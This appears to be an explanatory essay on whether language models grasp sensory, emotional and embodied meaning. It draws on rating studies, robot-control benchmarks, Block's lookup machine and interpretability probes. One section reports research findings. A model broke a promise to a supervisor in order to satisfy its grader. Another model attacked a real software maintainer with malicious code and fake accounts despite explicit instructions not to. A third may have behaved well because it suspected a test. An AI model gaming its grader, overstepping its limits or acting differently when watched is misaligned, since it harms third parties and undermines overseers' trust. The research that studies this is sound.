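In a rating task, participants score a word such as "sympathy" on one feature at a time. They might rate how strongly they relate it to human emotion on a scale from 1 to 7, then do the same for colour, taste, movement and other features. Researchers average people's scores for each word, collect scores from a model, and calculate the correlation between the two sets across hundreds or thousands of words. Some studies compare only the order of the words. If people's scores for smell are 5 for "coffee", 4 for "flower" and 0 for "thunder", and a model's are 3, 2 and 1, the orders match perfectly even though the scores differ.

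In a property-listing task, participants see a word such as "sympathy" and write down four things that come to mind, without being asked about emotion or smell. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reproduces the sample answer "hug, friends, joy, sun" from the instructions for one such task. A coder sorts the answers into categories. A hug counts as something we sense, friends as social, joy as an inner state, and the sun as a verbal association, a broad category that covers both symbolic links and abstract descriptions. Ten participants give forty answers, and the share of answers in each category is the word's profile.

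A rating shows whether participants can judge a connection when asked about it, while a list shows what they bring up themselves. You may know that weddings are noisy and still not mention noise when asked what weddings bring to mind.

### Senses and movement in older models

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture each word's meaning was, along with other features not specific to one sense. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experienced what each word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements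 of five body parts.

The models agreed with people best on non-sensory features, less well on the senses and worst on movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. They found no evidence that GPT-4 did worse on any of the seven non-sensory features, on four of the six senses or on two of the five kinds of movement. The other three models met this standard on two to four of the non-sensory features and on none of the senses or movements.

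People often mention flowers when they describe weddings, gifts and gardens, so it isn't surprising that a model learns that flowers are pleasant, but they write less about what their fingers do when they pick one. Xu and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the models' poor results on movement. Their other explanation is that our knowledge of movement depends more on having a body than our knowledge of colour does.

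When the researchers asked how much "you" experience something, the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". This made it a question about people in general, like the one blind participants answered about squirrels and velvet. The nurse who was born unable to feel pain could give "migraine" a high score on such a scale. Matching people's ratings shows that a model has learned what people experience, but does not show that it knows what any of it is like.

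All four models are now old. The researchers questioned the two GPT models in mid-2023, and newer models do much better on questions about the senses.

### What models bring up unprompted

Chlapanis and colleagues gave both kinds of task to 21 models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the listing task, each model produced ten lists for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "selection" and "stability".

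For each of the four categories, the researchers correlated the people's shares with the model's across all the nouns, then averaged the four results. For GPT-5.4, the calculation for the senses, inner states, social content and verbal associations is

(0.33 + 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.21) / 4 = 0.30.

They estimated that two separate groups of people would reach 0.97, which they call the human ceiling. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. The table shows results for three of the leading models, along with their performance when asked for ratings.

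| | Answers about inner states | Verbal associations | Match with people's lists | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) | 0.87 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less than half as often as people did. They mentioned things people can sense about as often as people did, but for different words. If people list sights and sounds for "adventure" and a model lists them for "theory", the totals can match even though the correlation across words is poor. The models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

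A second listing task, in which participants gave five clues from which a partner could guess a word, produced similar results. The human ceiling was 0.92 for both abstract and concrete words. The best model reached 0.37 on 235 abstract words, and the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on concrete words. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but the models also fell well short of the ceiling on concrete words, so the gap seems only to be larger for abstract ones.

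Some of the mismatch may come from the method. In the first task, people responded to German words and the models to English translations. This can't be the main reason, because the second task had no such difference and gave much the same result. A more serious worry is that the ceiling comes from comparing two groups of people, and personal quirks average out within a group. Ten lists from one model are more like ten lists from one person, which would presumably match a group's lists less well than another group's would. Pooling the lists of all 21 models raised the match only to 0.39, but the models resemble one another so closely that pooling them may not have the same effect as pooling different people.

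Chlapanis and colleagues also tried different instructions on three leading models. Asking them to answer as an ordinary person would, without trying to be complete or accurate, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly affected GPT-5.4's. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made all three less like people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Post-training seems to cause part of the difference between models and people. Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.45 before post-training and 0.36 afterwards on the same prompt. Even before post-training, it gave far more verbal associations than people do.

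### Having information and using it

The ratings in the last column of the table come from a task with 751 nouns and 14 features. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of 0.87. A fairer comparison between the rating task and the first listing task uses only the 93 nouns and the categories that the two tasks share. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated these words and 32% when they listed properties.

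So the models have a good deal of information about how people connect words with feelings and the senses, but unless asked to, they don't use it as people do. They resemble the blind people who knew objects' colours but relied on them less than sighted people did.

Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of this information inside two small models from Google. They separated the models' internal activity into simpler components, called features, and looked for features that were more active for words people rate highly on a scale such as emotion. For most of the 14 rating scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Strengthening a feature linked to social content raised the share of social answers in one model's lists by about 15 percentage points. However, the features were not very specific, and the researchers treat these results as exploratory.

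The unusual lists may not show poor understanding. Suppose one student responds to "theory" with "hypothesis, evidence, prediction, Darwin" and another with "classroom, boredom, chalk, headache". The first student's answers are nearly all verbal associations, while the second's are mostly about the senses and inner states, as people's answers tend to be. But the first student has given more evidence of knowing what a theory is. A more direct test of understanding in the clue-giving task would be whether a partner could guess the word from the model's clues. The correlations don't measure this, because they compare only the kinds of clue.

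The lists matter more on Barsalou's theory that to have a concept is to be able to re-enact experiences. If understanding "shame" means partly reliving the hot face and the wish to disappear, a thinker that rarely mentions inner states may be missing part of the concept. But that theory rests on evidence about people, and Chalmers notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no basis in the senses. So although the lists are good evidence that the models' concepts work differently from ours, they are weak evidence that the models lack them.

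The lists also show what a model tends to mention when it writes freely. A model that can state that failure often brings shame may still respond with a revision plan when someone says she has failed an exam.

### Whether images help

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone, with GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both text and images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on features that people connect with sight, including touch and how easy something is to picture. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. This would be expected if training on images of peaches also helped a model judge how peaches feel to people who touch them.

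But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its images, and size alone can greatly affect how closely a model's ratings match people's. Chlapanis and colleagues collected ratings from Llama 3.1, a Meta model that learned only from text. The small version's ratings for the senses correlated with people's at −0.16, and the large version's at 0.73. Size could also explain some of GPT-4's improvement, though it would not obviously explain why the gains were greatest on features related to sight.

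Chlapanis and colleagues also compared two sizes of text-only Qwen3 with versions that can process images. The image versions did slightly worse at listing properties and clearly worse at ratings. On ratings for the senses, the larger text-only model scored 0.81 and its image counterpart 0.30. The text-only result shows that a model can come close to people's ratings of colour, taste and touch without ever having processed an image. The comparison doesn't show that images do harm, because the two versions may differ in other parts of their training.

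### Colours and sounds learned from text

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres (timbre is what makes a violin sound different from a flute playing the same note). The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six domains.

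When colours are arranged by how similar people judge them to be, they form a wheel, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The models' judgments produced the same wheel. Their judgments of musical notes produced a spiral, as people's do, because a note resembles both its neighbours and the note an octave above. The models could not have memorised people's judgments of pitch and consonants, because the researchers had newly collected them. They could have read about octaves in books on music, but that would still be learning about sound from text.

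A colour wheel like this would help Hume's man, who has seen every shade of blue except one, but a text-only model has seen no colours. If we turned a perfectly even wheel by a third, every colour would keep the same neighbours, so the wheel alone would not show which position belongs to the colour of blood. However, human colour judgments are not perfectly even, and the irregularities may help to identify which colour belongs at each position.

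Some experiments suggest that words can be matched to images surprisingly well by using the relations between concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a survey of such work, describes a learning system that had one set of vectors for words and another for images. The system was given only a few links between them, such as which image went with "dog". It then had to pair two new words with two new images, and it chose the pairing in which the new words' relations to the known words best matched the new images' relations to the known images. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known links, and about 90% of the time with 83. In another study, researchers matched ten categories of picture with their names without any known links, with up to 100% accuracy.

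This favors Harnad's view of language, in which a few words tied directly to the world support all the others. It also partly answers the objection that many different worlds could fit the same network of words, at least for things that people can photograph. But someone has to supply the images before a text-only model can match words to them, and working out that "scarlet" goes with a certain color patch is not the same as seeing scarlet.

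Ramidi and Scharp also report a study in which people, a version of ChatGPT and an early Gemini model that could process images made 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The people and both models arranged the 1,854 objects in similar ways, using properties such as being an animal or having a fine pattern. Ramidi and Scharp argue that such agreement could come from the methods used, from the way human brains process information or from conditions on Earth. They therefore reject some researchers' conclusion that independently trained systems agree because they have discovered the basic structure of reality. If the agreement comes from the way human brains process information, it would still mean that people's writing preserves much of the structure of what they perceive.

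### Training models on people's ratings

The poor results on movement led Xu and colleagues to ask whether text contains too little information about it. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, provide some evidence that it does not. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience things such as an apple by seeing, hearing, moving a hand and so on. They then trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five kinds of movement, and tested it on 1,572 other words.

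The correlation between the model's overall arrangement of the test words and people's rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it. The original model scored "shouter" fairly similarly on every sense and movement, while the trained model gave high scores to hearing and mouth movements, as people do. The trained model's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales, and at least two of those seven must be for kinds of movement.

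Ratings of 2,358 words could hardly have taught the model which parts of the body people use in connection with 1,572 other words. More likely, the model had already learned much of this from text, and the training showed it how to express it as scores. The original model's ratings for sight, which correlated with people's at −0.08, support this interpretation. That model was trained partly on images and can describe lemons as yellow, so it had presumably learned that people see lemons and was probably using the scale in an odd way.

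Training the model only on Dutch ratings for the senses also improved its ratings of English words, including those for movement. But the improvement did not carry over well between different kinds of task. Wu and colleagues trained another copy on multiple-choice questions from a test in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The test has 1,400 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, which people should find easy to answer by imagining the situation. Training on them barely improved the model's ratings. If the training had given the model a better grasp of what things look and feel like, it should have helped with both tasks.

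Wu and colleagues say that their method narrows an "embodiment gap" between models and people. It does make the model's ratings more like people's, but the model received only numbers during the training and touched, heard and moved nothing. A model can therefore match people's ratings closely without any new contact with the world.

Another approach is to predict the ratings from the vectors that a model uses for words. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes such a system and tests it on made-up words. Neither people nor models can have learned facts about these words, but people still find that some suggest a sound or a sight more than others. The system's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste, but showed no reliable correlation for smell or mouth movements. So even the way a word looks or sounds carries some information about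 the senses, though it is hard to say how much this has to do with understanding.

### Models that control robots

In all of these tests, models answer with words or numbers about human experience. Controlling a robot tests a different ability, since a model can correctly describe how to carry a plate and still drop it when controlling a robot arm.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee filter and carrying a box to a shelf. For each task, a model practised five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, the lighting and details such as the tune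 or the height of the shelf.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at the piano, at adding on an abacus or at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

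Because the scenes changed, the models probably didn't succeed by replaying movements they had practised. They also had to act on what they saw and respond to the results, which is much closer to the kind of learning Davidson required than reading about boxes is. But the robot and its boxes were simulated, and the models stored what they learned from each attempt in their notes and code.

Results with real robots are similar. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five rounds "astonishingly good". The robotics company XDOF ran a more systematic test, in which models controlled two-armed robots in 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*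 (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had managed the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts, so the failures with laundry may not last long either.

Language models now rank first and second in an index of robot-control systems that the company Playground maintains, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) adds that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved and the robots are still slow. *Robot-Use Agents* gives one reason for this: a language model takes time to think between commands. The delay is a problem mainly when the robot must react quickly, for example when it starts to drop a box it is moving.

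How much of a robot's skill comes from the language model depends on how engineers connect the two. The AI company Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller, a separate program already trained to turn instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that such an arrangement connects the model's words to nothing new. Their objection is less convincing when the model also watches the result through a camera and changes its next command. We accept that a person understands "walk" even though she doesn't work out how to move each muscle in her leg.

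Robots have also done without touch in tasks that seemed to need it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he expected that a robot would have to sense force to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after learning from demonstrations in which a person steered the robot through the task hundreds of times. Touch is therefore not necessary for these skills, although the people who gave the demonstrations had all handled keys and knives themselves. A robot trained this way has never felt anything sticky, but to make a sandwich it has to allow for the way peanut butter clings to the knife and drags on the bread, which is part of what we know about stickiness.

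## What good performance shows when a machine's past is unlike ours

A woman who spreads peanut butter neatly on a slice of bread can probably spread jam too, and she will probably stop if the bread starts to tear. We expect this because we know roughly how people learn to use knives. A robot that learned from several hundred demonstrations might do just as well with jam, but its first neat slice is weaker evidence that it will, because we cannot infer its other abilities from what we know about how people grow up.

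Even if Davidson's theory of meaning is wrong, and a machine can mean dog by "dog" without the right past, we still have to decide how far to trust the machine in situations that nobody has tested. We can draw broad conclusions about a person from a few correct answers because we can guess what past produced those answers, and that past usually produced many other abilities too.

### One exam, two passes

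Suppose a nurse and a language model each score 92% on the same written exam in burn care. Their equal scores support different expectations about how they would handle situations the exam did not cover.

| Untested situation | After the nurse's pass | After the model's pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem in new words, with a different patient | She will almost certainly get it right | It will probably get it right, unless it relied on having the exam questions in its training text |
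| A rare chemical burn that few courses mention | She may not know what to do, and will probably ask someone | It may well know more than she does, but its mark is little evidence that it will admit it when it doesn't |
| Dressing a burn on a struggling child | She can probably do it, because nurses practise on patients before they qualify | No conclusion |
| A patient turns grey and stops talking | She will notice and get help | No conclusion, and a text-only model could not notice unless someone typed it in |
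| Obeying a safety rule that the candidate stated correctly | She usually will, though people cut corners when they are busy | Weak evidence that it will |
| The fortieth patient of a night shift | She will probably do worse, because she is tired | It will probably do no worse, because models do not get tired |

The nurse's mark is indirect evidence that she can dress a struggling child's burns. The exam didn't test this, but nearly everyone who takes it has spent months on hospital wards. Examiners rely on this because they can test only a small part of what a nurse needs. They choose questions that people can usually answer only if they have learned the rest. The way the model learned to answer those questions need not have given it the other abilities.

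If the questions were new to the model, its passing score of 92% is still good evidence that it will do about as well on more questions of the same sort. The night shift also shows that people have known weaknesses that we would be wrong to expect in a machine.

We can also learn what a machine's exam pass predicts. If hospitals had tried twenty models that passed the exam, and eighteen were also good at spotting infected burns in photographs, another model's pass would be some evidence that it could do the same. But developers change their training methods between models, so a new model may resemble the earlier ones much less than one nurse resembles another.

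### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine whose answers would be misleading no matter how long the exam was. People can type only a limited number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

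The machine then only has to search the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, it finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When she replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator typed, including questions she never thought of asking, so it has the right dispositions as well as a good record. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence of his own brilliance.

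Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but the system need not work as we do. If Martians wrote good articles and made films that we enjoyed, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different. He also thinks that if a machine could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its makers', just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents produced her.

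Davidson's hidden object also got its dispositions from its programmer, and Davidson objects to that origin. Block objects instead to what his machine does when it answers. He notes that the stored conversations could in principle have arisen by chance, without any programmers, and he would still not call the machine intelligent. We would only have to look inside the machine to discover how it produces its answers.

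Nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. This does not affect his argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample can refute a definition. But it does mean that no actual machine's good answers come from a list like this.

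Current language models do not simply look up stored answers either. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that does not occur in it. The model that recommended ants for an aardvark called Napoleon did not need to retrieve a stored conversation about one. However, a system that works out each answer afresh can still get it right for a bad reason.

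### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a program that seemed good at recognising horses in photographs. Researchers found that for some pictures it was relying on a watermark. All the horse photographs in its training set carried one, as did those in the test set, which came from the same collection. The program could label photographs it had never processed, so it was not looking up stored answers. Testing it on a thousand more photographs from that collection would have raised our confidence in it without revealing the problem.

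Budding also imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour might equally fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, or the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. If all the dogs so far were spaniels, we could not tell which rule described the network better. A picture of an Alsatian, which has pointed ears and round pupils, would help, but we would have to think of showing the network one. We rarely need such a test with people, because we already know that a child who has met a few dogs does not sort them by their ears alone.

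Exams can contain unintended clues to their answers. If the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually the right one, a model could score well by choosing long options. Examiners know how people usually get marks they don't deserve, but they did not design their exams for a candidate that has processed trillions of words.

### Behaviour that does not carry over

Developers often train models with a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves its users and one that merely pleases its grader will behave the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the developers or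 users preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to do what its own documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Someone who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the late version was fairly honest.

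In the other case, a model's answers were a poor guide to its actions. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

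The institute's researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more evidence they added, the more often the model answered that attacking would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

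People also do things they have called wrong, but we know many of the reasons, such as greed or exhaustion, and can watch for them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Of the six other models tested, five also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in a test. If so, its good conduct is uncertain evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

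### What training records can show

A language model's past can be less hidden than that of Davidson's machine, because its developers can keep the training text, the ratings and copies of the model from different stages. In some ways this is a better record than we have of any nurse's past, since nobody has a list of every sentence she has heard.

With such a record, we can search the training text for the exam questions and discount the model's answers to any we find. Researchers can also choose the training text themselves, which lets them test some sceptics' claim that models succeed only on tasks very similar to their training examples. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where each subject stood next to its verb, as in "The keys are lost." The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two.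 They could not have copied this from their training text, which contained no such sentences.

Saved versions of a machine let us observe part of its history later. In the experiment with promises, the gap between the two percentages was 16 points for the early version and 78 for the late one. This is good evidence that the late version's sensitivity to the grader developed during training, which no conversation with the finished model would have shown.

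But knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to know what it learned. Anyone with the horse photographs had the program's whole training set and could see the watermark, but people had to examine the program to find out that the watermark mattered. A language model's training text is also far too long for anyone to read, and outsiders often have no access to it. Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish why Mythos 5's answers and actions differed because they lacked detailed information about its training.

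### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. They need to find out whether a state carries a certain kind of information and whether the model uses that information.

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is "cabinet". If the model gives "are" the higher probability, it may be tracking whether the subject is singular or plural, or it may be relying on something else that usually gives the right answer.

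To test whether the information is present, researchers run the model on many sentences and record its internal activity for each one as a list of numbers, h. They then train a probe, a separate and very simple program, to predict from h whether the subject was singular or plural. The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in another list, w, and adds up the results to get a score, w · h. It predicts "plural" if the score is above a threshold. If its predictions are usually right for new sentences, h carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

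This does not show that the model uses the information. A patient's file may contain her shoe size without anyone using it to choose a dressing. To test for use, researchers remove the information and see what happens. In the simplest version, they replace h with

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.

The probe's score is now w · h′ = w · h − w · h = 0 for every sentence, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. If other probes still can, the researchers repeat the procedure. Then they let the model continue from the altered activity. If it starts writing "The keys to the cabinet is", and removing an equal amount of unrelated information does less damage, the model was probably using the information they removed. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

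Altering a state can also show how widely a model uses it. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. In Block's machine, changing one stored conversation would leave the others unchanged. The edited model's answers depended on a shared internal state, and that kind of dependence makes it reasonable to expect good answers to new questions. Budding calls such a state "tacit knowledge", meaning a structure that guides behaviour though nobody wrote it as a rule.

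Internal tests can therefore partly replace the background knowledge we have about people. If we found that a model's advice about burns relied on information about their depth rather than on the length of the question, we would have better grounds to trust it with a patient unlike any in the exam. We would still have to check other abilities separately.

### Whether the workings settle the meaning

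Davidson argued that we couldn't find out what a machine means just by looking inside it. In the essay that follows *Turing's Test*, he supposes that we know the whole program of a computer that really thinks. The program specifies which symbols follow which, so it explains why the machine produces certain marks on a screen, but not what the marks are about. A designer may intend some part of the program to represent Turin, but that doesn't mean it represents Turin *for the machine*. Similarly, someone who copied a person molecule by molecule might know everything about the copy's chemistry without knowing anything about its thoughts.

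He compares this to a drowsy man counting sheep to get to sleep. A few goats slip in among the sheep, and the man has forgotten both words, so he numbers the animals. The man can identify every sheep by its number, but he can't say that goats have horns, because he has no way to pick out goats in general. Similarly, we might have a complete list of a machine's internal states and still not be able to sort them by what they mean.

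This is a good reply to someone who knows only the program. A researcher with a probe knows more, because she compares the model's states with the sentences that produced them, which she has sorted into singular and plural herself. Davidson could answer that the classification is hers, not the machine's. The state that occurs with plural subjects may also occur with nouns that end in "s". She can separate the two by testing "children", a plural that doesn't end in "s", as we tested the Alsatian. But if two things affect the machine in exactly the same way, as dogs and cogs would, no test of its present workings will show which one its word applies to.

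Davidson also argues that we identify beliefs partly by what it would be reasonable to believe along with them. If a woman seems to believe that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she says the opposite, we have probably misunderstood her. A physical description of her brain does not include what she should believe. He concludes that we can tell whether a machine has beliefs only by trying to interpret its behaviour as we would a person's.

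The Eiffel Tower experiment supports him up to a point. The researchers knew that they had changed more than a single sentence because the model went on to say what someone *should* say if they believed the tower was in Berlin. They had to interpret its answers to see this. But by editing the model's internals, they also learned which state those answers depended on, which they could not have learned from the answers alone. Interpretation may have to come first, but researchers can add to it with evidence from inside the model.

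A further difficulty is that looking inside a model can show what it responds to, but not what it should respond to. When the altered model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", we call it a mistake, but nothing in the model's activity makes it one, since the network works just as its numbers determine. Similarly, suppose the photograph program fails to label a horse because the picture has no watermark. The program is wrong if its job is to detect horses, but right if its job is to detect watermarks.

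History might supply the missing standard. The man who learned "dog" from cogs is mistaken about his first real dog because of what he learned from, and on selection-based theories a state malfunctions when it fails to do what training kept it for. So examining a machine's present workings may lead us back to Davidson's demand for the right past. But even a complete history may not settle which standard applies. Watermarks and horses always appeared together in training, so the program scored well both for detecting watermarks and for labelling horses. We might say that its job is to detect horses because its designers wanted that, but then the standard is theirs, just as the meaning in Davidson's example was the programmer's.

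A system might instead supply a standard through how it corrects itself. Suppose a robot calls a distant shape a horse, walks round it, finds that it is a painted board and withdraws the claim without being told to. It treats the closer look as better evidence, so its word does not seem to apply to whatever looks like a horse from a distance. Its training presumably gave it this habit, but someone who rejects Davidson's view can say that the habit is now enough, wherever it came from. The habit would not separate dogs from cogs, which look alike from every side, so Davidson could still argue that history matters in that case.

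A hospital that tests a model on treating burns can set the standard itself, so it does not have to settle this question. It knows which treatments help patients recover and can count how often the model recommends them.

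## Whether to trust machines on pain, grief, taste and moral choices

It is easier to count healed burns than to measure whether someone gave good advice to a man whose father has just died, or to a woman deciding whether to report a friend for theft. People who cannot check the advice often ask instead whether the adviser has been through anything similar. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports on a trial of a chatbot for coping with stress, in which one participant did not trust the chatbot because software cannot feel emotions.

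### From lack of experience to lack of trust

Written out in full, that participant's reasoning might go like this:

1. An adviser can advise well about an experience only if he understands it.
2. Nobody understands an experience without having lived through it.
3. A language model has never lived through pain, grief, the taste of food or a hard moral choice.
4. So a language model does not understand these things (from 2 and 3).
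5. So it cannot advise well about them (from 1 and 4).
6. We should not trust an adviser on matters about which he cannot advise well.
7. So we should not trust a language model on pain, grief, taste or moral choices (from 5 and 6).

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in its first two premises. The first premise is plausible if understanding an experience means being able to reason well about it, for example about what causes it and what helps. The second is plausible if understanding an experience means knowing what it feels like.

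A person can give good advice about pain without having felt it. An experienced male obstetrician has never been in labour, but he has attended thousands of births, and he knows how the pain usually develops and what an epidural can do about it. His patients have reason to trust his advice on labour pain over that of a mother with no medical training.

A defender of the argument could reply that he has at least broken an arm or had toothache, and weaken the second premise to require only a similar experience. The test case is then the nurse who was born unable to feel pain. She might be slow to realise how much a patient is suffering if he hides it well. But after her thirty years on the wards, we would want to look at how her patients had done before deciding that she could not advise them. Experience can also mislead. A midwife whose own labour was short and easy may think a patient who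 screams is exaggerating.

The obstetrician does have advantages a model may lack. His patients have corrected him for years, and we know enough about how doctors train to expect him to have many abilities we haven't tested. So a model's lack of experience removes some familiar reasons for trusting it, but isn't by itself a reason to think its advice is bad.

### Four things people want from an adviser

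A woman expecting her first child may want an accurate prediction of how painful the birth is likely to be. She may want advice about whether to have an epidural, and need that advice to turn out well. She may ask her sister what giving birth was like because she wants first-hand testimony. If she is frightened, she may want to be with someone who understands her fear and cares about her.

Only testimony requires lived experience by its nature. The sister's account is valuable because she was there, and if she had made it up, it would not be testimony even if every detail were right. Being cared for requires someone capable of concern, but that person need not have had the same experience. The woman's husband can care about her fear without having given birth.

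We can judge predictions and advice by what happens afterwards. Lived experience is one way to become good at predicting and advising. Experiments can test whether training on text is another.

### Predicting what people feel

Models are good at recognising emotion in writing. Northwestern (2026) describes a study in which they judged the empathy in text conversations almost as well as human experts and much better than non-experts. This ability is useful to someone who wants to know how a letter of condolence will come across, though the study tested only feelings that people had put into words.

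Predicting how strongly people will react is harder. Ohio State's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two older OpenAI models compared with 940 people who had judged 60 good, bad and neutral actions. The models' predictions correlated highly with the people's average ratings but were clearly too high or too low for 52 of the 60 actions. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

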